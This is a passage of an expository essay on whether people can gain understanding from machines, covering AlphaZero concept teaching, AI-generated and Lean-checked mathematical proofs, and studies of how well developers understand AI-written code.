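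Each instruction must be one the hearer can already carry out. If Omar does not see why 7 × 99 is a multiple of 9, his teacher must divide that step into smaller ones. No instructions would help Carroll's Tortoise, who will not take any step. A teacher has an advantage over a written text because she can ask questions to find out where the hearer is stuck. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, doubted for related reasons that documentation alone could pass on a programmer's understanding of a program.

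A student can also follow every instruction without seeing which steps matter. Meno's boy agreed to each of Socrates' steps, but many of the teenagers in Patagonia who had also agreed to each step could not double a new square. The teacher therefore still has to test Omar on a new case.

The person who gives the instructions need not understand them. If Omar reads his teacher's notes aloud to a friend who is good with remainders, the friend may understand the digit test even though Omar does not. So a person could in principle gain understanding from a machine, whether or not the machine understands anything.

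### Learning chess from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learnt by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. It chooses moves but does not explain them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

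AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries out possible continuations. For any position, the activity in one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a second list of numbers, *v*, that could tell them apart:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

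Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activity at step *t* of the preferred continuation and of a worse one. The product *v* · *z* gives each position a score. If *v* measured how active White's pieces are, for example, the score would be higher in a continuation that AlphaZero preferred because it made them more active. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, tends to set most of them to zero, which keeps the pattern simple. The researchers called each such *v* a concept. To find advanced concepts, they used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves.

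The researchers tested whether each of these concepts was useful for teaching and discarded the 97.6% that were not. For each concept, they collected more positions that fitted it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, the student improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

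They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of those concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. A concept that passes this check is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but a human player may still have thought of it.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. One player's score rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, another's from 4 to 7 out of 12, a third's from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth's from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they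 improved from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight whole-number scores rise, three stay the same and two fall, and the average gain is 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than reported.

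The cause of the players' improvement is also unclear. The researchers acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They guarded against a similar problem with the student network by training it on random positions for comparison, but they report no such comparison for the grandmasters. A larger study could give some players lessons on unrelated AlphaZero positions and test everyone on the same puzzles.

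### Reasons or only better moves?

A player could match AlphaZero's moves more often without knowing why they are good. But the grandmasters also saw the continuations, which can show why a move works. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Later in AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange. White stands better here because the pawn move has exposed the black king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Someone who sees this can say what would change if the position were different, which is necessary for understanding why the move works.

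One grandmaster gave reasons of this kind for a quiet queen move in another puzzle, noting that it kept a knight out of e4 and prepared a pawn advance. So the players probably came to understand some individual moves, but there is much less evidence that they grasped the concepts. The researchers never named the concepts to them, and admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common, though both illustrate the same concept. The concepts also may not be AlphaZero's reasons, because a pattern can fit the program's preferences without producing them.

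One could test the players' understanding by changing a position slightly and asking them whether the plan still works. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for teaching: letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

### Explanations from language models

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can put an explanation into words and answer questions about it. If explanations are instructions, this gives the optimist a good argument. A model could divide a difficult step into smaller ones until Omar can follow each one. The model would not need to understand the digit test, since Omar could check each step himself.

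The argument is weaker when the hearer can't check the steps. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether language models correctly explain why their own actions work. He gave them two technical tasks, making compiled programs run better and choosing the settings for a training run. In the task where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the task where they could observe more, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell which ones were correct.

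The combined difference of 61 points has a wide margin of error, from 33 to 91, and Chacón Sartori says that it may not extend beyond these two tasks. He also tested the explanations, not people who had learnt from them. His results are therefore a reason to be cautious about explanations that the hearer cannot check, but they do not show how often people gain understanding from a language model and how often they only seem to.

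A model's explanation may teach a subject soundly and still mislead people about how the model itself works. A child could learn addition from Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, although the model does not add that way.

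## Proofs that are checked but not understood

People can confirm every step of an explanation and still feel that they have not understood it. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, quote the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that for most people, understanding a proof means more than checking that each step follows the rules. They also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

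Checking is easier to separate from understanding in mathematics than in other subjects. A written proof can contain everything a reader needs to check it, so a reader who has checked it and still doesn't understand it must lack something other than evidence. By contrast, someone who reads that faulty wiring caused a fire can't check the wires from the page, so they may lack evidence as well as understanding.

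### A proof in one sentence

In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. The prime 13 is small enough that a reader can work through the proof by hand.

Zagier starts with all the ways of writing the prime as x² + 4yz, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For 13 there are three: (1,1,3), (1,3,1) and (3,1,1). The aim is to show that at least one of these triples has y = z, because 4yz is then the square of 2y. He gives a rule that turns each triple into a triple from the same list:

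- If x is less than y − z, the new triple is (x + 2z, z, y − x − z).
- If x lies between y − z and 2y, it is (2y − x, y, x − y + z).
- If x is greater than 2y, it is (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

The rule turns (1,3,1) into (3,1,1) and (3,1,1) into (1,3,1), so these two are partners. It leaves (1,1,3) unchanged. That triple has no partner, so the number of triples is odd.

Swapping y and z pairs the triples in a different way, making (1,1,3) and (1,3,1) partners. Since an odd number of triples cannot all pair up, at least one must stay the same under the swap, which means that it has y = z. Here that triple is (3,1,1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

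For 13 we could have found this by looking at the list, but the argument works for any prime p of the right kind. A reader has to confirm that the rule always gives another triple from the list, that applying it twice gives back the original triple, and that it leaves exactly one triple unchanged. These checks need only school algebra. For example, an unchanged triple must have x = y, so p = x² + 4xz = x(x + 4z). Since p is prime, x must be 1, so z has only one possible value.

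The reader can confirm all of this and still have no idea why anyone would choose that rule. Gupta and Pruthi apply some tests of understanding proposed by the logician Jeremy Avigad, such as picking out the key step, giving an outline, and explaining why a step was a natural one to try. Someone who has only checked the algebra will struggle with the last. Zagier had condensed an argument by Roger Heath-Brown, who had drawn on work by Joseph Liouville, but knowing this doesn't help much because it explains where Zagier got the rule and not why such a rule exists.

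A geometric picture that Alexander Spivak described in 2007 shows why. Each triple becomes a windmill, with a square of side x in the middle and four identical rectangles around it, one along each side and all turning the same way. Each rectangle extends y units along the side of the square and sticks out by z, so the total area is x² + 4yz. The windmill for (3,1,1) is a 3 × 3 square with a single unit square at one end of each side. We can also cut the same outline into a unit square in the centre and four 3 × 1 strips, which gives the windmill for (1,3,1). Zagier's rule only recuts the outline. The windmill for (1,1,3) is a plus sign with long arms, which we can cut in only one way, so it has no partner.

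The picture also shows why Zagier starts with x² + 4yz. He wants a square surrounded by four equal squares of side y, because those four together make one square of side 2y. He first allows four rectangles instead, then shows that in at least one case they must be squares.

Someone who sees this can also say what would change if the number were not prime. The number 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but it has two plus signs, (1,1,5) and (3,3,1), because 21 is both 1 × 21 and 3 × 7. Two triples left over make the total even, so the swap can pair all the triples and need not leave one with y = z. Indeed, 21 is not the sum of two squares. The picture makes this kind of question much easier to answer, though it makes the theorem no more certain than the algebra did.

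### The four colour theorem

Zagier's reader can at least check the whole proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, but no reader could check their proof by hand.

They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of patterns of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed that each pattern is "reducible", meaning that one can shrink the map so that a four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. But the smaller map does have a four-colouring, since the original was the smallest map without one. The original must therefore have one too, which is a contradiction. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put the number of patterns at 1,936.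 People can follow the strategy easily enough but have to rely on the computer to check the cases. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts that Haken told a congress two years later that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always taken a proof to be something a person can survey from beginning to end, and nobody had surveyed the proof of the four-colour theorem. He argued that believing the theorem because a computer had run successfully was like believing the result of an experiment, so mathematicians who accepted the proof had changed what they meant by "proof".

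Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof, so mathematicians had changed only how they check proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians already relied on long calculations, and that trusting a calculation means assuming the person or machine doing it made no mistakes. These replies seem right about whether we know the theorem is true. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by using a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step, to confirm the whole argument.

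Even so, many mathematicians remained dissatisfied. William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which Thurston measured the success of mathematicians' work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

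Thurston had learnt this partly from his own success. In the 1970s he quickly proved many of the main results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject and advised one another not to enter it because, they said, he was finishing it off. He thought plenty remained to be done. He came to believe that his colleagues had wanted a way of thinking about foliations more than a list of answers, and in later work he put more effort into explaining the background.

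### What a proof assistant checks

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After several years the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. So Hales led a project called Flyspeck, which used a proof assistant to complete a formal proof in 2014. According to Yu and Jia, the formal proof has about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps, which would take one person centuries to read. But Gamburd points out that a person devised the strategy and can explain it to someone else.

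A proof assistant takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

The kernel may contain errors too. Yu and Jia mention a bug in the proof assistant Coq that briefly let it certify false theorems. Programmers have therefore written the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI results, in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

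No kernel can check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. If someone writes Zagier's theorem in Lean but allows the two numbers to be any real numbers instead of whole numbers, the theorem becomes trivial, since 13 = (√13)² + 0², and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they do not include −1. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore change its meaning without producing an error.

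*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about a Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Software can do most of the work of answering the last three, but people have to answer the first, which requires them to understand the statement and every definition it depends on, though not the proof.

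### The AI-generated proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture with a proof that people could read. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε greater than 0. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive ε, however small, refutes the conjecture.

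Alon and colleagues could also explain why people had missed the idea. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The natural way to generalise this is to choose a different system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, shows that this gives roughly the same bound whichever system one chooses, so there is no sign that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. Sawin then found a simpler way to complete the argument, with one prime number where the model had used many. The mathematicians understand the proof better than they understand the model's choices. They still do not know why it chose one family of number systems when another would have been slightly simpler.

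Readers differ in how much they get from even a readable proof. Daniel Litt, who knows the relevant number theory, checked the argument and soon convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment, but he would have recommended it to a leading journal if asked for a quick opinion. He estimated the proof's difficulty by imagining the hints an expert would need to find it, beginning with "look for a counterexample", and guessed that the list would be fairly short. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and his answer was a qualified yes. He thought it showed that number theory bears more on such questions than they had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

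In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* count of 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt. Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without them could contain errors. A reader of a manuscript without a Lean proof may therefore neither understand it nor have any assurance that it is correct.

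People can sometimes turn a Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) gives the example of another of Erdős's problems, number 728, which two AI systems solved together in Lean early that year. Sothanaphan then translated the proof into an argument that people can read. But this takes time and expertise. Tao reports that a website of Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for many of them.

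#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow governed by them can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, with a write-up and a Lean version. In the construction, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official problem allows.

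The write-up has 166 pages and the Lean version 616,000 lines. Gamburd, writing on 20 September, knew of nobody who had read the write-up in full. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the write-up and the Lean version do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who worked through all 166 pages might therefore understand a proof that Lean had not checked.

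Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that, as of late November, the Clay institute had said the problem had "apparently been settled" but had not completed its review. OpenAI had said it did not intend to claim the prize. The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and won general acceptance. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also posted a 79-page paper claiming that a flow can reach infinite speed with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for one step, so nobody could fully check the paper.

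#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check with a second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

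Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026), Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in those parts and his summary of them "might make zero sense". He had helped to build the proof without fully understanding it, much as the makers of the minimal cell kept genes whose purpose they did not know.

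Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has begun to write an explanation with the help of several AI models. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements. It does not prove any of them outright, and it relies on the Lean proof for some of what it needs. Readers can learn from it how the hypothesis follows from these statements, though no one has yet explained why all of them are true.

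Mathematicians could trust the proof Alpöge announced but could not follow it. Torres notes that on the day of the announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and for people to follow. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, so mathematicians could not yet trust it.

### Do unread proofs count as progress?

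Gamburd wants mathematicians to agree that nothing counts as mathematics until a person has understood it and can show someone else why it is true. He accepts that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not checked. He compares such a theorem to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could work through the proof. If a proof is too long or tangled for anyone to follow, he thinks people would have to accept the theorem as medieval believers accepted articles of faith. He does not include the Navier–Stokes proof among these, since people can presumably still read it, but he expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs before long.

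People can check the result without taking Anthropic's word for it, so the comparison with faith exaggerates how much they depend on the company that produced the proof. Rubinstein started from Alpöge's files, ran his own checks and published the scripts so that others could repeat them. People still have to trust the checking software, and Gamburd is right that it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

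He also claims that for three centuries mathematicians understood whatever they had proved, apart from a few disputed cases. Moradifam mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills roughly ten thousand journal pages. Mathematicians use the theorem without expecting any one person to hold the whole proof in mind. Gamburd could reply that somebody understood each part, which may not be true of a proof written by a machine.

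Yu and Jia describe the opposite view, that machines should lead and understanding can come later. Its supporters point out that people used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. But the comparison partly weakens their case, because the early users of calculus had fruitful ideas without rigour, while people who have only a Lean proof have complete rigour but lack the ideas.

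A correct proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof turns them into theorems, which is surely progress. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was very excited that the problem had been solved but called the proof "slightly unsatisfying", which is also reasonable. In early December the Clay institute had still not decided whether to award the prize, presumably to Alpöge, because its rules predate such proofs.

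Tao's account allows for both reactions. He divides solving a problem into stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. On this view, an unread proof is a real but unfinished contribution. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, and Tao expects a kind of "proof indigestion" as results accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Better writing by AI models would help only up to a point. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as a lemma written with unusual care, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A very polished text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

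Formal proofs can also help readers. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links written proofs to Lean versions so that readers can try out numbers and see what each step gives. One theorem states that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. If a reader sets x to 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the program marks the steps that no longer hold. In a small study of 16 people, those who used these features answered questions about a proof more correctly and in more detail than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. The prototype handles only short algebraic proofs, for which the researchers had an AI model write Lean code that followed the written argument step by step. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge has published only the code.

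## Understanding a program written by someone or something else

People who have a working program usually want to change it, whereas mathematicians can leave a correct proof alone. A shop's billing program needs a new tax rate, then a new kind of discount, then a link to a different bank. Whoever makes these changes has to know which parts of the program depend on which others. A program that passes every test can still become useless to its owners if nobody understands it well enough to change it.

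### Programming as building a theory

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. This is close to what philosophers now call understanding a system.

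Suppose a school has a program that emails parents when a child is absent, and the program holds every message until eleven o'clock. In Naur's view, a programmer who has the theory of this program can do three things:

1. She can explain how each part relates to the world outside. Teachers take the register at nine, but late pupils keep arriving until half past ten.
2. She can say why each part is as it is. The program waits, instead of sending a correction later, because early messages frightened parents in the first week.
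3. She can respond sensibly to new demands. If the school also wants to tell parents when a child misses an afternoon lesson, she sees that the same problem will arise and that the program already has a way of dealing with it.

A newcomer reading the program text finds an instruction to wait until eleven. The original programmer could explain the reason in a comment, so Naur's case rests mainly on the third ability, which requires a programmer to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that no rules can capture this kind of similarity, just as none can capture how people recognise a face or a tune. He also repeated Ryle's argument that people cannot act intelligently just by following rules, because they would need further rules for following those rules, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress, in which Achilles has to keep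 adding premises to his notebook.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can carry out. Group A had written a good compiler for one programming language. Group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and group A gave them the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Group A saw at once that several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The proposals instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

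Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective. Naur's explanation is that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all work. Some extend the design naturally and others patch around it, and only a person with the theory can tell which. Tests cannot distinguish the two kinds of change because both work, just as Thompson's scoring could not distinguish between circuits that worked in different ways.

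Naur gave a second example, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would be useful to them. Programmers at individual factories had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

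### Whether newcomers can revive an old program

Naur thought that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (Sweigart, 2025) quotes him as saying that rebuilding the theory "merely from the documentation, is strictly impossible". He thought a new team would do better to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh. Newcomers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who already have it.

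On Naur's account, one need not have written a program to understand it. An apprentice who wrote none of the original compiler could come to understand it as well as group A did. He thought contact with people who understand the program was essential, whether or not one helped to write it.

But newcomers do seem to learn old programs without such contact. Al Sweigart, who writes programming textbooks, objects that a person can understand a program by reading its source code, even if this is slow and messy. He thinks documentation usually fails because companies neglect it once the software works, and that starting over is often a mistake. The computer scientist Donald Knuth agreed with Naur that programming is theory building, but called the claim about documentation an "unproved assertion" and had more faith in better documentation methods. Jimmy Miller, who quotes Knuth, replies that the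 claim is not so easy to drop, because it is a main part of Naur's view and not just a consequence of it.

Miller is probably right about what Naur meant, but the rest of Naur's view does not depend on that claim. The theory could matter more than the text even if a patient reader can build a theory from the text. Naur's point about similarity does not rule this out. Nobody can state rules for recognising a face, yet people learn to recognise faces from photographs, and a programmer might likewise learn a design from many examples of how its authors used it.

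People have also built theories of systems with far less information than group B had. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their small network adds from its weights, although no one had ever had a theory of it to pass on. They recovered how the network works, but it had no designer's reasons to recover. Reading would not reveal that the school's first messages frightened parents if nobody wrote this down. So Naur seems right that reading can't recover reasons that depend on unrecorded facts about the world, but wrong that it can never be enough.

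His compiler story does not settle how much it matters who wrote a program. Group A had written the compiler, but they had also spent much more time with it than group B, and may have been better programmers. To separate these factors, one would want the same person to work with their own code and with code written by someone or something else.

### Errors in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran an experiment with 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each person was given three short Java tasks, which were to remove the last line break from a text, turn a percentage into a grade, and calculate an invoice. They wrote the code for one task by hand, produced the code for another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which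 condition. The code had to pass a set of tests, and the participants did not know that their own understanding would be tested afterwards.

The researchers then planted errors, such as a minus in place of a plus or a reversed condition, in the code each person had produced and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

| | Wrote the code by hand | Produced it with a chatbot | Had never seen it |
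|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Average time spent producing the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |

In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks, writing the code by hand saved about 55 seconds per error compared with never having seen it, and producing it with a chatbot saved about 46. Writing by hand raised the share of errors found by 22 percentage points, and using a chatbot raised it by about 13. So people gained most of the advantage over someone new to the code without writing it themselves.

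The source of that advantage is harder to identify. With the chatbot, participants still had to describe the problem, judge the answers and repair what failed. In the researchers' own trials, the model never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants had also spent about 15 minutes with the chatbot's code and none with the unseen code. The remaining benefit of writing by hand is less certain. It cut the time per error by an estimated 22%, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%.

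Part of that benefit came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, against 34% in the chatbot's code. Applied to the totals, these shares imply that they found roughly 50 errors in their own code and 74 in the chatbot's without remembering the original, so remembered errors account for the whole advantage of handwritten code in the number found. The lower figure for their own code does not mean that they reasoned less well about it, since they did not need to reason about lines they remembered. But people can remember that a line contained a plus sign without understanding why it was there.

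Five participants described something closer to understanding. They thought the mistakes they had made while producing the code taught them where to look for errors later, which fits the idea that builders learn most when something goes wrong. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them had stopped as soon as the tests passed and added, "That's a problem for my future self."

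The experiment had other limits besides its small number of participants. Each task was a single short method, a block of code that does one job, so there was no larger design to preserve or damage. The chatbot used a modest model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and a stronger model might have left people less to repair. The unseen code contained five errors and the other code four, so the figures for people reading unseen code are only roughly comparable with the rest. Participants also searched for the errors in the same session, when their memory of the code was fresh. The results don't show whether group B could have caught up with group A.

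### Coding agents and chatbots

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a program's files itself, so its user may not write any code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot that could not see the user's code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The students did not know they would later have to answer questions about their code or extend it.

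The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did worse on most of the twelve questions that a language model had written about each student's own code:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
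| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is on the question about equivalent snippets, where agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is not surprising, because they hadn't written either snippet. But the two snippets do the same thing, so this question measures memory for wording more than understanding. The gap on the purpose of the code is better evidence that agent users understood less.

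The students who used agents did no worse at predicting the effect of a change. A typical question was what would happen if the loop that draws the board skipped the last row. Philosophers such as Grimm would use this kind of question to test understanding, so the result is some evidence against the researchers' conclusion that agents harm it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing the code. The questions were not trivial, since both groups got about a quarter of them wrong, but students saw the relevant snippet and could answer some from general knowledge of web pages. There were also so few students that the true difference between the groups could be ten or fifteen points in either direction.

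Changing the program is a more direct test of understanding. The students had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and add a reset button, and both groups could use only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others, although they had started from better code. In the researchers' statistical model, better code helped the agent users about as much as weaker comprehension held them back. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign students to different levels of comprehension, so some other difference between students may explain part of the link between comprehension and success.

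How people used the agent may also matter. Students who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, and those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. But the first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and still scored below the average for chatbot users. Students who knew more produced better websites with a chatbot, but with an agent, novices' websites were as good as anyone's. A teacher or employer therefore could not have told from an agent user's website whether the student understood it.

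Two other small studies had broadly similar results. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, described by Oertel and colleagues, 15 people worked on an existing program. An AI assistant improved their performance but not their comprehension, though people who frequently verified its work tended to understand more. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI, but those who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain or transfer what they had done.

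Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied how AI assistance affects learning. They had 52 developers do tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, then quizzed them on what they had learnt about it, which they could also use in later programs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with AI assistance scored 17% lower and did not finish significantly faster. The 17% could mean percentage points or a share of the other group's score, but either way the difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people without AI would score above the average of those with it.

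Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that developers who asked the AI for explanations still learnt the library, while those who handed over the coding or the debugging scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more able or more interested. The sessions were also short. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website over several years and found that practice resembling AI use was associated with slightly slower improvement after the release of ChatGPT. He found no significant link among people who had qualified for contests that ban AI. But he had to infer AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, which can have other causes.

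### Cognitive debt

Since the 1990s, programmers have used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a team creates for itself later by releasing hasty code. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, popularised the term "cognitive debt" for a lack of understanding that grows in the same way, but in the developers' minds rather than in the code. Even if an AI agent has written clear code, the people responsible for it may no longer know what it is supposed to do or how to change it. Storey explicitly follows Naur, and adds that a program's theory is usually spread across many people.

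Storey's main example is a team of students building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but she found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. She thought this was the bigger problem, though she allows that the code may have been messy too. She does not say how much of it AI had written, so the case illustrates cognitive debt but is weaker evidence that AI causes it.

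*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt more exactly as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for present or future work. On this definition, ignorance is a debt only if someone will need the knowledge. A prototype that its owners throw away next week may leave no debt even if nobody understood it, and a developer may not need to understand the payments code if a colleague does.

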